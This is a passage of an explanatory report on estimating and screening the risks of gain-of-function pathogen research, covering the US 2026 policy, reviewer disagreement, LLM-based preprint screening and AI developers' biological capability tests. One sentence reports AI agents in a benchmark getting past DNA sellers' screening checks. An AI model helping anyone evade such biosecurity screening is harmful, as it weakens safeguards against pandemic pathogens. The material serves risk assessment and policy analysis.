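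Independent safety arguments help because all of them would have to fail before a catastrophe could happen. The LHC review argued that black holes would evaporate, that any stable ones would carry an electric charge and so stop inside the Earth or the Sun, both of which have survived, and that dense stars would have shown the damage even if both claims were wrong. If each argument had a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing and the failures were unrelated, the chance of all three failing would be one in a billion. In practice the arguments share some physics, so the improvement is smaller but still worthwhile.

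### Two estimates for the same kind of virus

Biologists have no equivalent of cosmic rays, but they do have records of accidents. In December 2014, two months into the US pause on funding some gain-of-function research, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby used these records to estimate the risk of a pandemic. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, multiplied together the following quantities:

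- **Infection of a worker.** US laboratories registered to handle dangerous pathogens reported four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years. That is about 0.2 percent per laboratory per year.
- **Escape from control.** Models of flu outbreaks gave a 5 to 60 percent chance that one infected worker would start an epidemic that spread around the world. Multiplying by 0.2 percent gives a chance of a pandemic of about 0.01 to 0.1 percent per laboratory-year.
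- **Deaths.** Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the virus would kill between 1 and 60 percent of those infected.

The result was an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did this work. The article puts the smallest pandemic at 2 million deaths, but its own inputs multiply to about 17 million. The expected toll of 2,000 makes sense only with the larger number. The error does not affect the conclusion, but it illustrates how easily arithmetic goes wrong in a risk assessment.

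Lipsitch and Inglesby listed reasons the estimate might be too high. For example, most such work takes place in laboratories with extra precautions, and a virus that spreads among ferrets may not spread among people. The estimate might also be too low, because the 2,044 laboratory-years included laboratories at other containment levels and some countries have weaker standards than the United States.

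Ron Fouchier, whose group had done one of the ferret experiments, replied within weeks. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he estimated that work in his Rotterdam laboratory would lead to an infection that spread to someone else less than once in 33 billion years. He compared this with the age of the Earth, about 5 billion years.

For a laboratory with ten workers, Fouchier's probability is about 40 million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's. The difference comes from seven changes:

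| Fouchier's change | Reduces the risk by a factor of about |
|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections (none reported) and divides by people, not laboratories | 14 |
| Sealed cabinets, protective equipment, training and working in pairs | 10 |
| Vaccination of workers | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after any known exposure | 5 |
| Infected workers shed less virus because of the vaccine and drugs | 100 |
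| Quarantine of exposed workers | 100 |
| The virus spreads less easily than pandemic flu | 2 |

Trials support the figures for vaccines and antiviral drugs, though those trials did not study people exposed to this virus. The factor of 10 for containment is an assumption, as Fouchier says. The largest reductions come from shedding and quarantine, which together account for a factor of 10,000.

Lipsitch and Inglesby disputed the first step in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015). When nobody has observed an event in n laboratory-years, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ n. Here that is 3 ÷ 2,044, or 0.15 percent, hardly lower than their original 0.2 percent. They also noted that high-containment laboratories in several other countries had reported accidental infections during roughly the same period, and that underreporting is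 normal. They thought dividing by the number of people was misleading too, because many people with permission to enter a laboratory spend little time there. Records from the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, which counted hours worked, showed three infections in 634,500 hours, or about 1 percent per full-time worker per year.

Fouchier's safeguards can also fail together, because quarantine and prompt drug treatment both depend on someone noticing the exposure. *Assessing and managing the risks of potential pandemic pathogen research* (Rozell, 2015) cites an estimate that 5 to 15 percent of laboratory escapes would go undetected. If 5 percent of infected workers went unnoticed and mixed with other people normally, quarantine would reduce the average risk of spread by a factor of about 17, not 100. At 15 percent, the factor would be about 6.

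The same point follows more generally from the formula for flawed arguments. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that Fouchier's safety factors are badly wrong and that, if they are, Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate of 0.01 percent per year is correct. The overall risk is then at least one in a million per year, more than 30,000 times Fouchier's figure of once in 33 billion years. A 1 percent chance that Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate is far too high would barely lower it. Fouchier's figure is not credible for something that depends on people following procedures, though this doesn't prove that Lipsitch and Inglesby were right.

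Fouchier had a stronger argument when he said that a general accident rate is a poor guide to the risk at an unusually careful laboratory. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape*, used a 10 percent chance that an infection in the community would become a pandemic. Fouchier answered in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015) that Klotz had not explained how to adjust the numbers for the safety measures at Fouchier's laboratory, which he called "the key challenge in this debate". His critics had good reasons to doubt his adjustments, but making no adjustment also requires an assumption, that the safety measures do not reduce the risk.

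He also pointed out that natural flu pandemics occur about every 30 years, so the next one is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest estimate of the risk from one laboratory, however, about 33 laboratories doing this work would create as much risk as nature does, and at their lowest, about 330 would. The natural risk is also a poor reason to add more, unless the research helps to reduce it.

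### The official assessment and the missing data

The US government had meanwhile ordered a larger study of risks and benefits, which the consultancy Gryphon Scientific completed in 2016. Gryphon concluded that too little was known about human error in biology laboratories to predict how often accidents would cause infections, so it mostly compared modified viruses with natural ones. It found that some changes, such as making a coronavirus or a bird flu virus spread more easily between people, could increase the risk considerably, while others would add little. Gryphon didn't put numbers on the benefits, so its study couldn't be used to calculate whether they outweighed the risks.

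Comparing two viruses in the same laboratory was a sensible way to use weak data. The error rate is the same for both, so no one needs to know how often workers make mistakes. But the comparison cannot show whether even the less risky experiment is safe enough. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the biosecurity board recommended lifting the funding pause once the government had a system for reviewing risky projects. Funding resumed in December 2017.

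Data on laboratory accidents have not improved much. The United States still has no uniform system for reporting them, and the Congressional Research Service reported in 2025 that some never become known outside the institution where they happened. It also cites an estimate that private organisations carry out about a quarter of US research on human pathogens, and much of that private work may fall outside rules tied to federal funding. So nobody can calculate a reliable national accident rate, let alone one for a particular kind of experiment.

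Estimates for a single building can also vary widely. The Department of Homeland Security's first figures for a planned animal disease laboratory in Kansas implied a chance of almost 70 percent that foot-and-mouth virus would escape and cause an infection within 50 years. After changes to the design and the analysis, the department put that chance at 0.11 percent.

### Why misuse is harder to calculate

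These estimates cover only accidents. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted the official assessment to also cover deliberate misuse, including someone stealing a pathogen from a laboratory or recreating a virus from a published paper. They noted that scientists had previously used pathogens from their own laboratories to cause harm. Inglesby and Relman (2016), in *How likely is it that biological agents will be used deliberately*, complained that participants in the debate had paid little attention to this danger.

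Accident rates are useful because next year's workers will probably make mistakes about as often as last year's. But an attacker chooses what to do, and may choose a method because defenders have neglected it. Past attacks are too few to give a rate, and they provide little information about people who would have attacked if they had known how. Governments may also keep the best evidence about such people secret.

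Suppose that publishing a result gives 1,000 people the ability to cause a pandemic, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per year of trying and succeeding. The total risk is about 0.1 percent per year. If 100,000 people have the ability, it is about 10 percent. Nobody knows the number of people or the chance per person to within a factor of ten, and both can change long after publication as equipment gets cheaper or political conflicts get worse. The risk also continues after the laboratory destroys the virus, because a published paper cannot be recalled.

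### What the numbers are still good for

People have to decide whether to fund an experiment even if they cannot calculate its risk. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which is mainly about AI, argues that risk managers often have to use imprecise, disputed probabilities from expert judgement, and that there is no alternative when doing nothing is itself a choice. It also says that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. When estimates are that large, it matters less that the argument behind them may be flawed, because adding one in a million to several percent changes almost nothing.

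For smaller risks, it often helps to work backwards from the expected harm people would accept. Suppose a government would tolerate at most one expected death per laboratory-year from an experiment whose accidental release would kill 17 million people. The chance of a pandemic must then be at most 1 in 17 million per year. Fouchier's estimate is well below this limit and Lipsitch and Inglesby's is at least 1,700 times the limit, so the decision depends on whether the safety measures work as well as Fouchier assumed.

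No accident record could settle that directly, because by the same rule of 3 ÷ n, a laboratory would need about 51 million years without a release to show that its rate was low enough. But people can test the separate safeguards much more quickly, by measuring how often gloves leak, how much virus a vaccinated ferret sheds, and how many workers report a staged exposure during a drill. Some of these tests would probably replace a factor of 100 with a much smaller one, and they would also show the laboratory what to fix.

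Estimates are also useful for comparing ways of answering the same question. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that the money for a dangerous experiment could usually pay for other flu research instead. If some of that research is safer and nearly as informative, a funder can refuse the dangerous experiment without knowing whether its chance of starting a pandemic is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 10 million.

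## How do research funders pick out dangerous projects, and how reliably?

Research funders cannot fully assess the risks of every proposal, so they need a filter to pick out the few that warrant a close look. The US government has tried several since 2004. Lists of pathogens are easy to apply but miss any danger not on them. Expert judgement can cover any danger, but it varies between reviewers.

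### Lists of experiments and lists of agents

In 2004 a committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink, published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that informed people should discuss before anyone carried them out or published the results. These were experiments that would:

- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
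- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The committee listed experiments by what they might achieve, without limiting the list to particular microbes. It also recommended a national biosecurity advisory board, which was later set up and reviewed the ferret papers.

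The first binding US rules were much narrower. In late March 2012, while the board was reconsidering those papers, the government told its agencies to look for research that combined one of 15 named agents and toxins with one of seven listed effects. Reviewers asked whether a project was dual-use research of concern only if it met both conditions. A 2014 policy extended the review duty to universities and other institutions. As Congress's auditors explain in GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), institutions that worked with any of the 15 agents had to set up a review committee, called an institutional review entity.

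The agent list made the rules easy to apply, because researchers know whether they work with anthrax. Most biologists could quickly tell that the rules did not apply to them. But the list did not include coronaviruses or mousepox, so the rules would not have covered the mousepox experiment that caused alarm in 2001.

From 2017 the health department ran a separate review, which relied more on judgement, for experiments that might make a potential pandemic pathogen more transmissible or virulent. At NIH, outside scientists looked for hazards while scoring a proposal, and staff then went through a safety checklist. A committee at NIH's infectious disease institute decided whether the project needed the department's review. If it did, the researchers could accept the review, remove the risky part or submit a new proposal. In 2023 GAO recommended standard terms so that staff would identify these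 proposals consistently. The department had not adopted the recommendation by December 2025.

A 2024 policy, due to start on 6 May 2025, would have merged the two systems and used a much longer list of agents. On 5 May, President Trump issued Executive Order 14292, which gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy, but the replacement took more than 14 months. The Congressional Research Service noted that nobody could be sure which rules applied in the meantime.

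### What the July 2026 policy prohibits

The new rules, set out in the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), apply to any microorganism, infectious material or toxin that can harm people, animals, plants or other living things. They don't use a list of agents to decide which research is dangerous, although a separate programme still uses one to control who may possess certain pathogens and toxins.

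Federal agencies may not fund research that meets the policy's definition of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research, which has two parts. The research must seek, achieve or have a "substantial risk" of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent's harmful effects worse (a footnote includes the creation of mirror organisms here)
- disrupting a beneficial immune response or the protection given by a vaccine
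- making the agent resistant to useful preventive measures or treatments, or harder to detect
- making the agent more stable, more transmissible or easier to disperse
- changing which species or tissues the agent infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to the agent
- creating or re-creating an eradicated or extinct agent

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", meaning substantial harm to something like public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. Examples include an outbreak that fills hospitals until the health system cannot function properly, and trade losses in an important farm product. Harm caused by the spread of information also counts.

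The seven outcomes are nearly the same as the seven effects in the 2012 rules. But they now apply to every agent, and they can lead to a ban instead of a review.

Funders have to rely mainly on the test of societal consequences to pick out dangerous projects, because the outcomes alone cover a lot of harmless biology. For instance, doctors sometimes treat bacterial infections with phages, and a researcher who adapts a phage to attack a new strain of bacteria has changed which organisms it infects. Scientists also breed mice that can catch human diseases so that they can test vaccines, which makes the mice more susceptible. The ban should not cover either project, because neither is likely to hurt society, but someone has to judge how likely that harm is.

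Under another footnote, if research would contribute to a vaccine or treatment, that benefit "should be weighed against" the possible harm. A project's benefits may therefore affect whether it counts as DGOF research at all, so the rule is partly a balancing exercise, even though it looks like a flat ban. Reviewers will find the benefits hard to judge. GAO found no broad agreement about how far research of this kind had led directly to vaccines and treatments.

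### Prohibited research and "potential" dangerous research

The policy also has a category called potential DGOF research, which "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes and have serious consequences for society. An agency may fund such a project only after a review finds that it does not meet the definition of DGOF research.

The two categories differ mainly in likelihood. Under the definitions, an outcome is potential if experts in the field would expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood". They do not need to be confident that it will happen, but an outcome that is technically possible and "highly unlikely" does not count. Agencies can therefore fund a project normally if a dangerous outcome is highly unlikely, must send it for review if the likelihood is non-trivial, and must refuse it if there is a substantial risk. The policy does not attach numbers to these three levels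 or define "substantial risk".

The levels also don't vary with how bad the outcome would be, once it is bad enough to count as significant. Suppose an experiment had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a pandemic flu virus, which the laboratory would then work with for a year without realising. By Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates, the expected toll would be 2 to 1,400 deaths. Many experts would call a 1 in 1,000 chance highly unlikely, in which case the experiment would need no special review. It would make more sense to set a lower likelihood threshold for review when the possible harm is a pandemic than when it is a fall in grain exports.

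### The path through review

The scientist in charge of a project, known as the principal investigator, first decides whether the work meets either definition and must state this in writing before applying for federal money. If the investigator thinks it may, they do an initial analysis of the risks and benefits with their institution's review entity, a committee of at least five people with relevant expertise. An official at the institution also certifies that the application is accurate.

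If the agency is interested in funding the project, the investigator and the committee then prepare a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risks. The plan must include any changes needed to keep the experiment from becoming DGOF research. All of this goes to a single independent review body that serves every federal agency. Its members are officials and outside experts in subjects ranging from microbiology to law enforcement. The body should make a recommendation within 90 days when feasible, or within 30 days for some projects needed in an emergency or for national security. The agency makes the final decision.

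The agency also checks the statements of investigators who declared no danger. The review body may audit up to 25 percent of these statements each year, chosen at random.

Investigators have to keep watching for danger after the work starts. If a project begins to look like potential DGOF research, they should stop and inform the agency. If it may meet the full definition, they must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. There was no such mid-project check when researchers altered the mousepox virus. Under the 2026 rules, they would have had to stop when vaccinated mice began to die. That would have prevented further experiments, but they would already have made the dangerous discovery.

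An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years. The same penalties can apply to an investigator who fails "to recognize and report" unexpected DGOF research, so a scientist could be punished for an honest misjudgement as well as for hiding something.

Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves certain foreign countries, institutions or people. A scientist may use software to design a new biological agent, but the rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make it. The exemption keeps much ordinary modelling out of the review system, but it fits poorly with the rest of the policy, which recognises that information can be dangerous by itself. A good enough design for a pandemic virus might be a serious hazard before anyone made the virus. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk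 life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will set up a group to follow developments in AI and biology, including computational research.

### A ban without its review body

The government gave agencies 90 days, until 18 October 2026, to establish the review body. Guidance for research institutions was due after 120 days, on 17 November. As of early December, the government does not appear to have announced either. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of policy changes with entries up to 16 November, still advised institutions to watch for guidance from the agencies.

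The deadline for guidance is slightly unclear because another part of the policy allows departments 180 days, until mid-January 2027. NIH is using the shorter period, according to its *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Projects that NIH suspended in 2025 as possible DGOF research must wait until both the guidance and the review body exist. NIH also matters more than the other agencies. It funded most of the research covered by the 2024 policy, according to an article published by COGR, an association of research institutions.

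The prohibition is in place, but for now nobody is responsible for deciding difficult cases. Good guidance could fix some of the problems with the wording, especially if it included worked examples of projects on either side of each boundary.

### Too loose and too strict

SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that vague wording will complicate the new rules. Marc Lipsitch has argued for years that the government should control risky pathogen research more strictly, but he also criticizes the rules. He thinks they could prove either too loose or too strict in practice, according to a Chinese-language account, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same account reports that Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist and biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, believes the rules are meant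 to discourage all research on infectious disease.

Lipsitch's two worries are compatible because the wording allows for both. An investigator who is confident in the laboratory's safety may decide that serious consequences are highly unlikely and declare nothing, which lets a dangerous project through. Another investigator with a similar project may read the list of outcomes, think about five years without funding, and abandon work that might have been useful.

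The American Society for Microbiology argues that the categories are so broad that stopping all the research they cover would leave the country less able to deal with outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps prevent and treat disease.

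The government argues that the old system was worse. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, from the health department's preparedness agency (ASPR), describes the earlier rules as "multiple, complex and subjective policies" and the new policy as a single, clear standard. It also says that the policy is not intended to hinder basic or applied research, and that the development of vaccines and other medical countermeasures can continue. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* emphasises the independent assessments, which mean that a project's institution and funder no longer decide alone.

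The government is right that one standard is easier to follow than several overlapping ones, and dropping the agent list closes a gap. But the new standard is not clearly less subjective. Whether a laboratory had one of 15 agents was a question of fact, while reviewers must use their own judgment to decide what counts as a "non-trivial likelihood" or "significant negative societal consequences." The policy can work well only if reviewers reach similar judgments about the same project.

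### How far reviewers agree

Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025) had tested this before the policy came out. In *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, 18 experienced reviewers and 49 students assessed the same four projects from iGEM, an international competition in which student teams engineer organisms. A separate group of experts had helped choose the projects, all of which raised some concern about misuse. None used an agent on the official lists, so the rules then in force would not have required a review.

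Each participant read a four- to eight-page description of a project and answered questions adapted from the government's guide for reviewers. They then rated its risk from 1 to 5 and decided which of eight measures to recommend, such as better security, more training, changing the project or stopping it. Eight to 11 experts assessed each project.

For two of the projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five points on the scale. They also disagreed about what to do. Two experts chosen at random gave the same answer on about 60 percent of the measures. This sounds like moderate agreement, but the average expert recommended only 2.43 of the eight. If two people picked measures at random at that rate, the chance that they would agree about any one measure would be

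(0.30 × 0.30) + (0.70 × 0.70) = 0.58.

By this rough comparison, the experts agreed barely more often than they would have by chance. They agreed more often about whether to change or stop a project, 81 percent of the time, largely because few of them wanted to do either.

The disagreement about stopping is still the most worrying result. Two of the eight experts who answered that question would have stopped a project labelled "Insect vectors", and one of eight would have stopped a project involving the drug psilocybin. Under the rules at the time, as under the 2026 policy, an institution's review committee needed only five members. If a quarter of all experts would stop a project, the chance that a random committee of five includes none of them is

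(1 − 0.25)⁵ = 0.24.

If one in eight would stop it, the chance is 51 percent. So whether a committee hears the argument for stopping may depend on who happens to sit on it. Greene and colleagues point out that when members of a group already agree, discussion tends to make them more certain.

### What expertise added

The experts' risk ratings varied as much as the students', and the experts were no more confident in their ratings. On average, they rated the projects less risky than the students did (2.32 against 2.93). Much of the difference came from the psilocybin project, which the experts rated 1.80 and the students 3.50. The two groups may have understood the question differently, because it was not obvious whether making an illegal drug counts as a dual-use risk. A sentence in the instructions could have clarified this.

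No expert thought that synthetic biologists were generally too cautious, but 29 percent of the students did. Even so, the students recommended more precautions per project. The experts may have known more about what the precautions would cost, or may have expected more projects to fail.

The students rated each project before and after working through the government's questions, and their average ratings barely changed. If experts respond the same way, longer forms will do little to improve screening, though written answers can still help others check a decision.

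The study probably overstates how much real committees would disagree. The participants worked alone, could not ask the project teams for more information, and assessed projects that were neither obviously safe nor obviously dangerous. Experts would presumably agree more about a plan to make smallpox more contagious. But funders need sophisticated screening for the borderline cases, which the 2026 policy sends to review.

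Discussion and better information do not always bring agreement. The biosecurity board had both in 2012 and still split 12 to 6 over Fouchier's paper. A panel of five chosen at random from those 18 members, deciding by majority vote, would have had an 18 percent chance of reaching the opposite decision.

Greene and colleagues suggest that committee members form a view privately and share it before discussion begins, so that confident or senior people do not steer the discussion. They also want reviewers to explain exactly what might be harmed and how, instead of giving only a score. Both changes would require few resources, and the second would show whether two reviewers disagree about the facts or about how much risk to accept. They suggest handling disagreements about acceptable risk as US nuclear regulators do, by setting a limit so cautious that nearly everyone should accept it.

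A single national review body should also reduce inconsistency, because the same people will decide all the hardest cases. But it can review only what investigators, institutions and agencies send it, plus whatever it finds through audits.

### Screening by computer

Software can apply one set of instructions to far more documents than any committee could read. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) tried this on 52,713 papers posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, a server where biologists share papers before peer review. The software screened only titles and abstracts.

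The screen worked in two stages. A keyword search for dangerous agents and related terms kept 2,361 papers, or 4.5 percent of those searched. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, then read the 1,000 most recent of these and scored each three times, from 0 to 5, on 17 criteria, such as whether the work might make a pathogen more virulent. The screen flagged a paper if its average score on any criterion was at least 3.

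The screen flagged 232 papers, or 23.2 percent of those the model read. That rate applies only to papers that matched the keyword search, which had already removed more than 95 percent of the biology preprints. If the model had flagged the matches it did not read at the same rate, the total would have been about 550, or 1 percent of the original collection.

To check the screen, Sharma and colleagues also gave the model 500 biology preprints that the keyword search had rejected and 500 from a server that mostly covers other sciences. Both groups scored close to zero on average, compared with 1.16 for the keyword matches. So the model can tell papers about dangerous pathogens from papers about something else, but a keyword search can largely do that already. Telling a dangerous study of a pathogen from a harmless one is harder, and the screen's accuracy at this is unknown because nobody checked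 its flags against expert judgements on a large scale.

There are reasons to doubt the model's flags. Its instructions included the example of a study comparing how flu viruses from people, cattle and mountain lions spread among hamsters. Judging by its title, the study compared viruses that already existed, yet it was scored 3 out of 5 for enhancing a pathogen, which is enough for a flag. A screen that follows such examples will flag a lot of ordinary virus surveillance.

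The choice of model also made a large difference. When a second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored the same papers, the average was 0.19 instead of 1.16. GPT-4.1's own scores also varied across the three readings. Sharma and colleagues measured their consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Only eight of the 17 criteria reached 0.67, a common minimum for tentative conclusions.

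Like earlier lists, the screen can miss dangers that aren't on it. Its published list of agents includes neither mousepox nor mirror bacteria, so a paper about either might never have reached the model. Both models tested are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may judge papers better. But a better model would not help with papers that the keyword search had already discarded, and measuring any improvement would require a set of cases that experts have judged carefully.

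### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms if danger is rare. Suppose that one project in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a screen catches 90 percent of dangerous projects and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. Among 100,000 projects there are 100 dangerous ones, and the screen catches 90 of them. It also flags 5 percent of the 99,900 safe projects, which is 4,995. The share of flagged projects that are really dangerous is

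90 ÷ (90 + 4,995) = 0.018,

or about 2 percent. The screen is wrong 98 percent of the times it raises an alarm, even though it is right about 95 percent of all projects.

How often the screen's alarms are correct depends heavily on how common dangerous projects are, and experts disagree widely about that. In the study by Greene and colleagues, experts' estimates of how much synthetic biology research could be dual-use research of concern ranged from 3 to 100 percent, with an average of 46 percent. The screen's alarms would be correct 36 percent of the time if the true figure were 3 percent, and 94 percent of the time if it were 46 percent. Reviewers who disagree about how common dangerous projects are will therefore disagree about how likely a flagged project is to be dangerous, even if they trust the screen equally.

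A figure well below 3 percent seems more realistic for the catastrophic dangers discussed here. A flag should then be a reason to look more closely at a project, not to refuse it. If funders refused every flagged project, they would reject 55 safe projects for each dangerous one they stopped.

A second review can sort the flagged projects. The table shows the results for 100,000 projects if the second reviewers are as accurate as the first and make their mistakes independently.

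| Rule | Dangerous projects caught (out of 100) | Safe projects flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 90 | 4,995 | 2% |
| Two reviews, both must flag | 81 | 250 | 24% |
| Two reviews, either can flag | 99 | 9,740 | 1% |

Requiring both reviews to agree removes 95 percent of the false alarms, but it also lets nine more dangerous projects through. Each further review that can clear a project will also clear some dangerous ones. After three reviews, about 85 percent of the projects still flagged would be dangerous, but 27 of the 100 dangerous projects would have been cleared or missed. The first review should be quick and flag projects readily, because later reviewers can correct a false alarm but never see a project that the first review missed. The later reviews can be slower and stricter about evidence, because they handle far fewer projects.

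The calculation is too optimistic if the reviewers tend to miss the same dangers. Two committees that read the same form, written by the same investigator, may well make the same mistake. A second review adds more when the reviewers bring different knowledge, as the immunologists and ecologists did with mirror life.

In the 2026 system, investigators review their own work first. They know it better than anyone, but they also want the funding, and declaring a possible danger adds months of assessment. The threat of penalties encourages them to declare more. If it leads them to declare twice as many safe projects, only about 1 percent of declared projects will be dangerous, and the review body may spend most of its time on harmless work.

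The audits are meant to find dangerous projects that investigators did not declare. If investigators were as accurate as the screen in the example, about 94,900 statements would declare no danger, and ten of them would be wrong. Auditors who checked a random quarter of the statements, about 23,700, would find two or three of the ten, even if they never made a mistake. Choosing many of the audits by risk would be better. This may be the best use for an automated screen, since a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary audit. Some audits should remain random, because they are the only way to find out what both the investigators and the screen are missing.

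The figures of 90 and 5 percent are invented, because nobody has measured how accurate any of these filters is. The review body could start measuring accuracy by secretly adding clearly dangerous and clearly harmless test projects to its caseload and counting how many its reviewers get right.

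## How do AI developers test for dangerous capabilities?

AI developers can test a model before anyone outside the company uses it, whereas reviewers of biology research have to judge an experiment from a written plan. Developers need to test because nobody can predict in detail which abilities a model will gain from training. Since 2023 the leading companies have published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they look for and what they will do if they find them.

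### How a safety framework works

A company first describes how a model could lead to a catastrophe. In biology, the usual worry is that an AI model could give someone who wants to start a pandemic the skill they lack. The company then sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which this becomes a serious danger, and chooses tests that should give warning before a model reaches it. Finally, it commits in advance to either having certain safeguards ready or stopping.

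Kent advised physicists to agree on acceptable risks before anyone proposed a particular experiment. It makes sense for AI developers to do the same before they test a model, because a company with a finished model and impatient customers will be tempted to accept whatever risk it finds.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds only for dangers that meet five criteria. There must be a plausible way for the AI's ability to cause harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure that ability. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must also be harm that people could not already cause without advanced AI, and it must either happen at once or be impossible to remedy. This last criterion sensibly gives priority to irreversible harm. The measurement criterion is more of a problem, because a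 danger that nobody can measure yet may be just as large. OpenAI studies such dangers separately but sets no thresholds for them.

Estimating the danger involves a lot of guesswork. In its report on the Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data, but said it could still use them to decide which scenarios to prioritise.

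Developers also struggle to know how early their tests will warn them of danger. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to flag a model that might become dangerous before its next full assessment. Anthropic's first policy required its tests to give warning with a safety margin of a sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in efficiency. According to Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy, the company admitted in 2024 that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish this margin and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its methods. It replaced the number with informal estimates.

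### Three definitions of the same danger

All three companies worry about a model that would help people with modest skills or resources make a biological weapon, but they define the danger differently.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | People or groups with low to medium resources |
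| What the help leads to | Weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Known biological or chemical threats | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Compared with | No fixed date | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |
| Other threshold | Higher: help for a well-funded team making new weapons as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | Higher: help for experts creating a new, highly dangerous agent, or production without human involvement | Lower: attacks causing significant but not severe harm |

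The fixed comparison matters because small improvements add up. If each of five successive models raised a novice's chance of success by 30 percent, none would look alarming next to the one before it. Together they would multiply the chance by

1.3⁵ = 3.7.

The companies partly give up this protection when they decide what to do about a dangerous model. Google DeepMind may take into account that other public models are just as capable and less well protected, which makes the added risk from its own model look small. *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reported that OpenAI said in April 2025 it might "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) allows the same kind of argument, but if the argument plays a major role in a decision, the company's board and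 an independent trust that helps govern the company must both approve. Any one of these comparisons may be accurate, but if every company relies on them, the least careful developer sets the standard for all.

The companies also promise different things at the higher thresholds. OpenAI says it will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic promises to apply protections at least as strong as those at the lower threshold to more kinds of request. It thinks safety would require more from the industry as a whole, including security that would probably stop even well-resourced groups from stealing a model, but it recommends these measures without promising to provide them.

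### Questions, tasks and trials

In the simplest tests, developers ask a model questions. One example is the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting test used in the forecast that came true years early. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8 percent on this test, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1 percent. Companies can run such tests quickly on every new model.

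Other tests give the model software tools and a job to finish. In one set, ABC-Bench, all the AI agents did better than the median human expert at designing DNA fragments, getting past the checks that DNA sellers use, and automating laboratory work. In three follow-up experiments, a laboratory robot assembled DNA using programs written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high. These tasks are closer to real work than answering questions, although someone still had to provide the robot and the materials.

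The most direct test is to give some people a model and others only the internet, then compare how well they do. Early trials found little difference. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a slight benefit, which could have been chance. The research organisation RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that people made with and without AI.

Active Site's randomised trial is still the best recent trial of laboratory work. It found that AI did not significantly help novices complete three core tasks. The nonprofit registered its plan in advance and kept the investigators from knowing who was in which group. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks analysed individually, most clearly at growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded against 55.3 percent of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance.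 Pooling the tasks gave a best estimate that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial had about 76 people in each group, and 6.6 percent of those without AI succeeded. By a standard calculation, it had an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit only if AI raised the success rate to about 22 percent. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of summer 2025 did not make novices several times more likely to succeed, but weak evidence that they did not double the chance.

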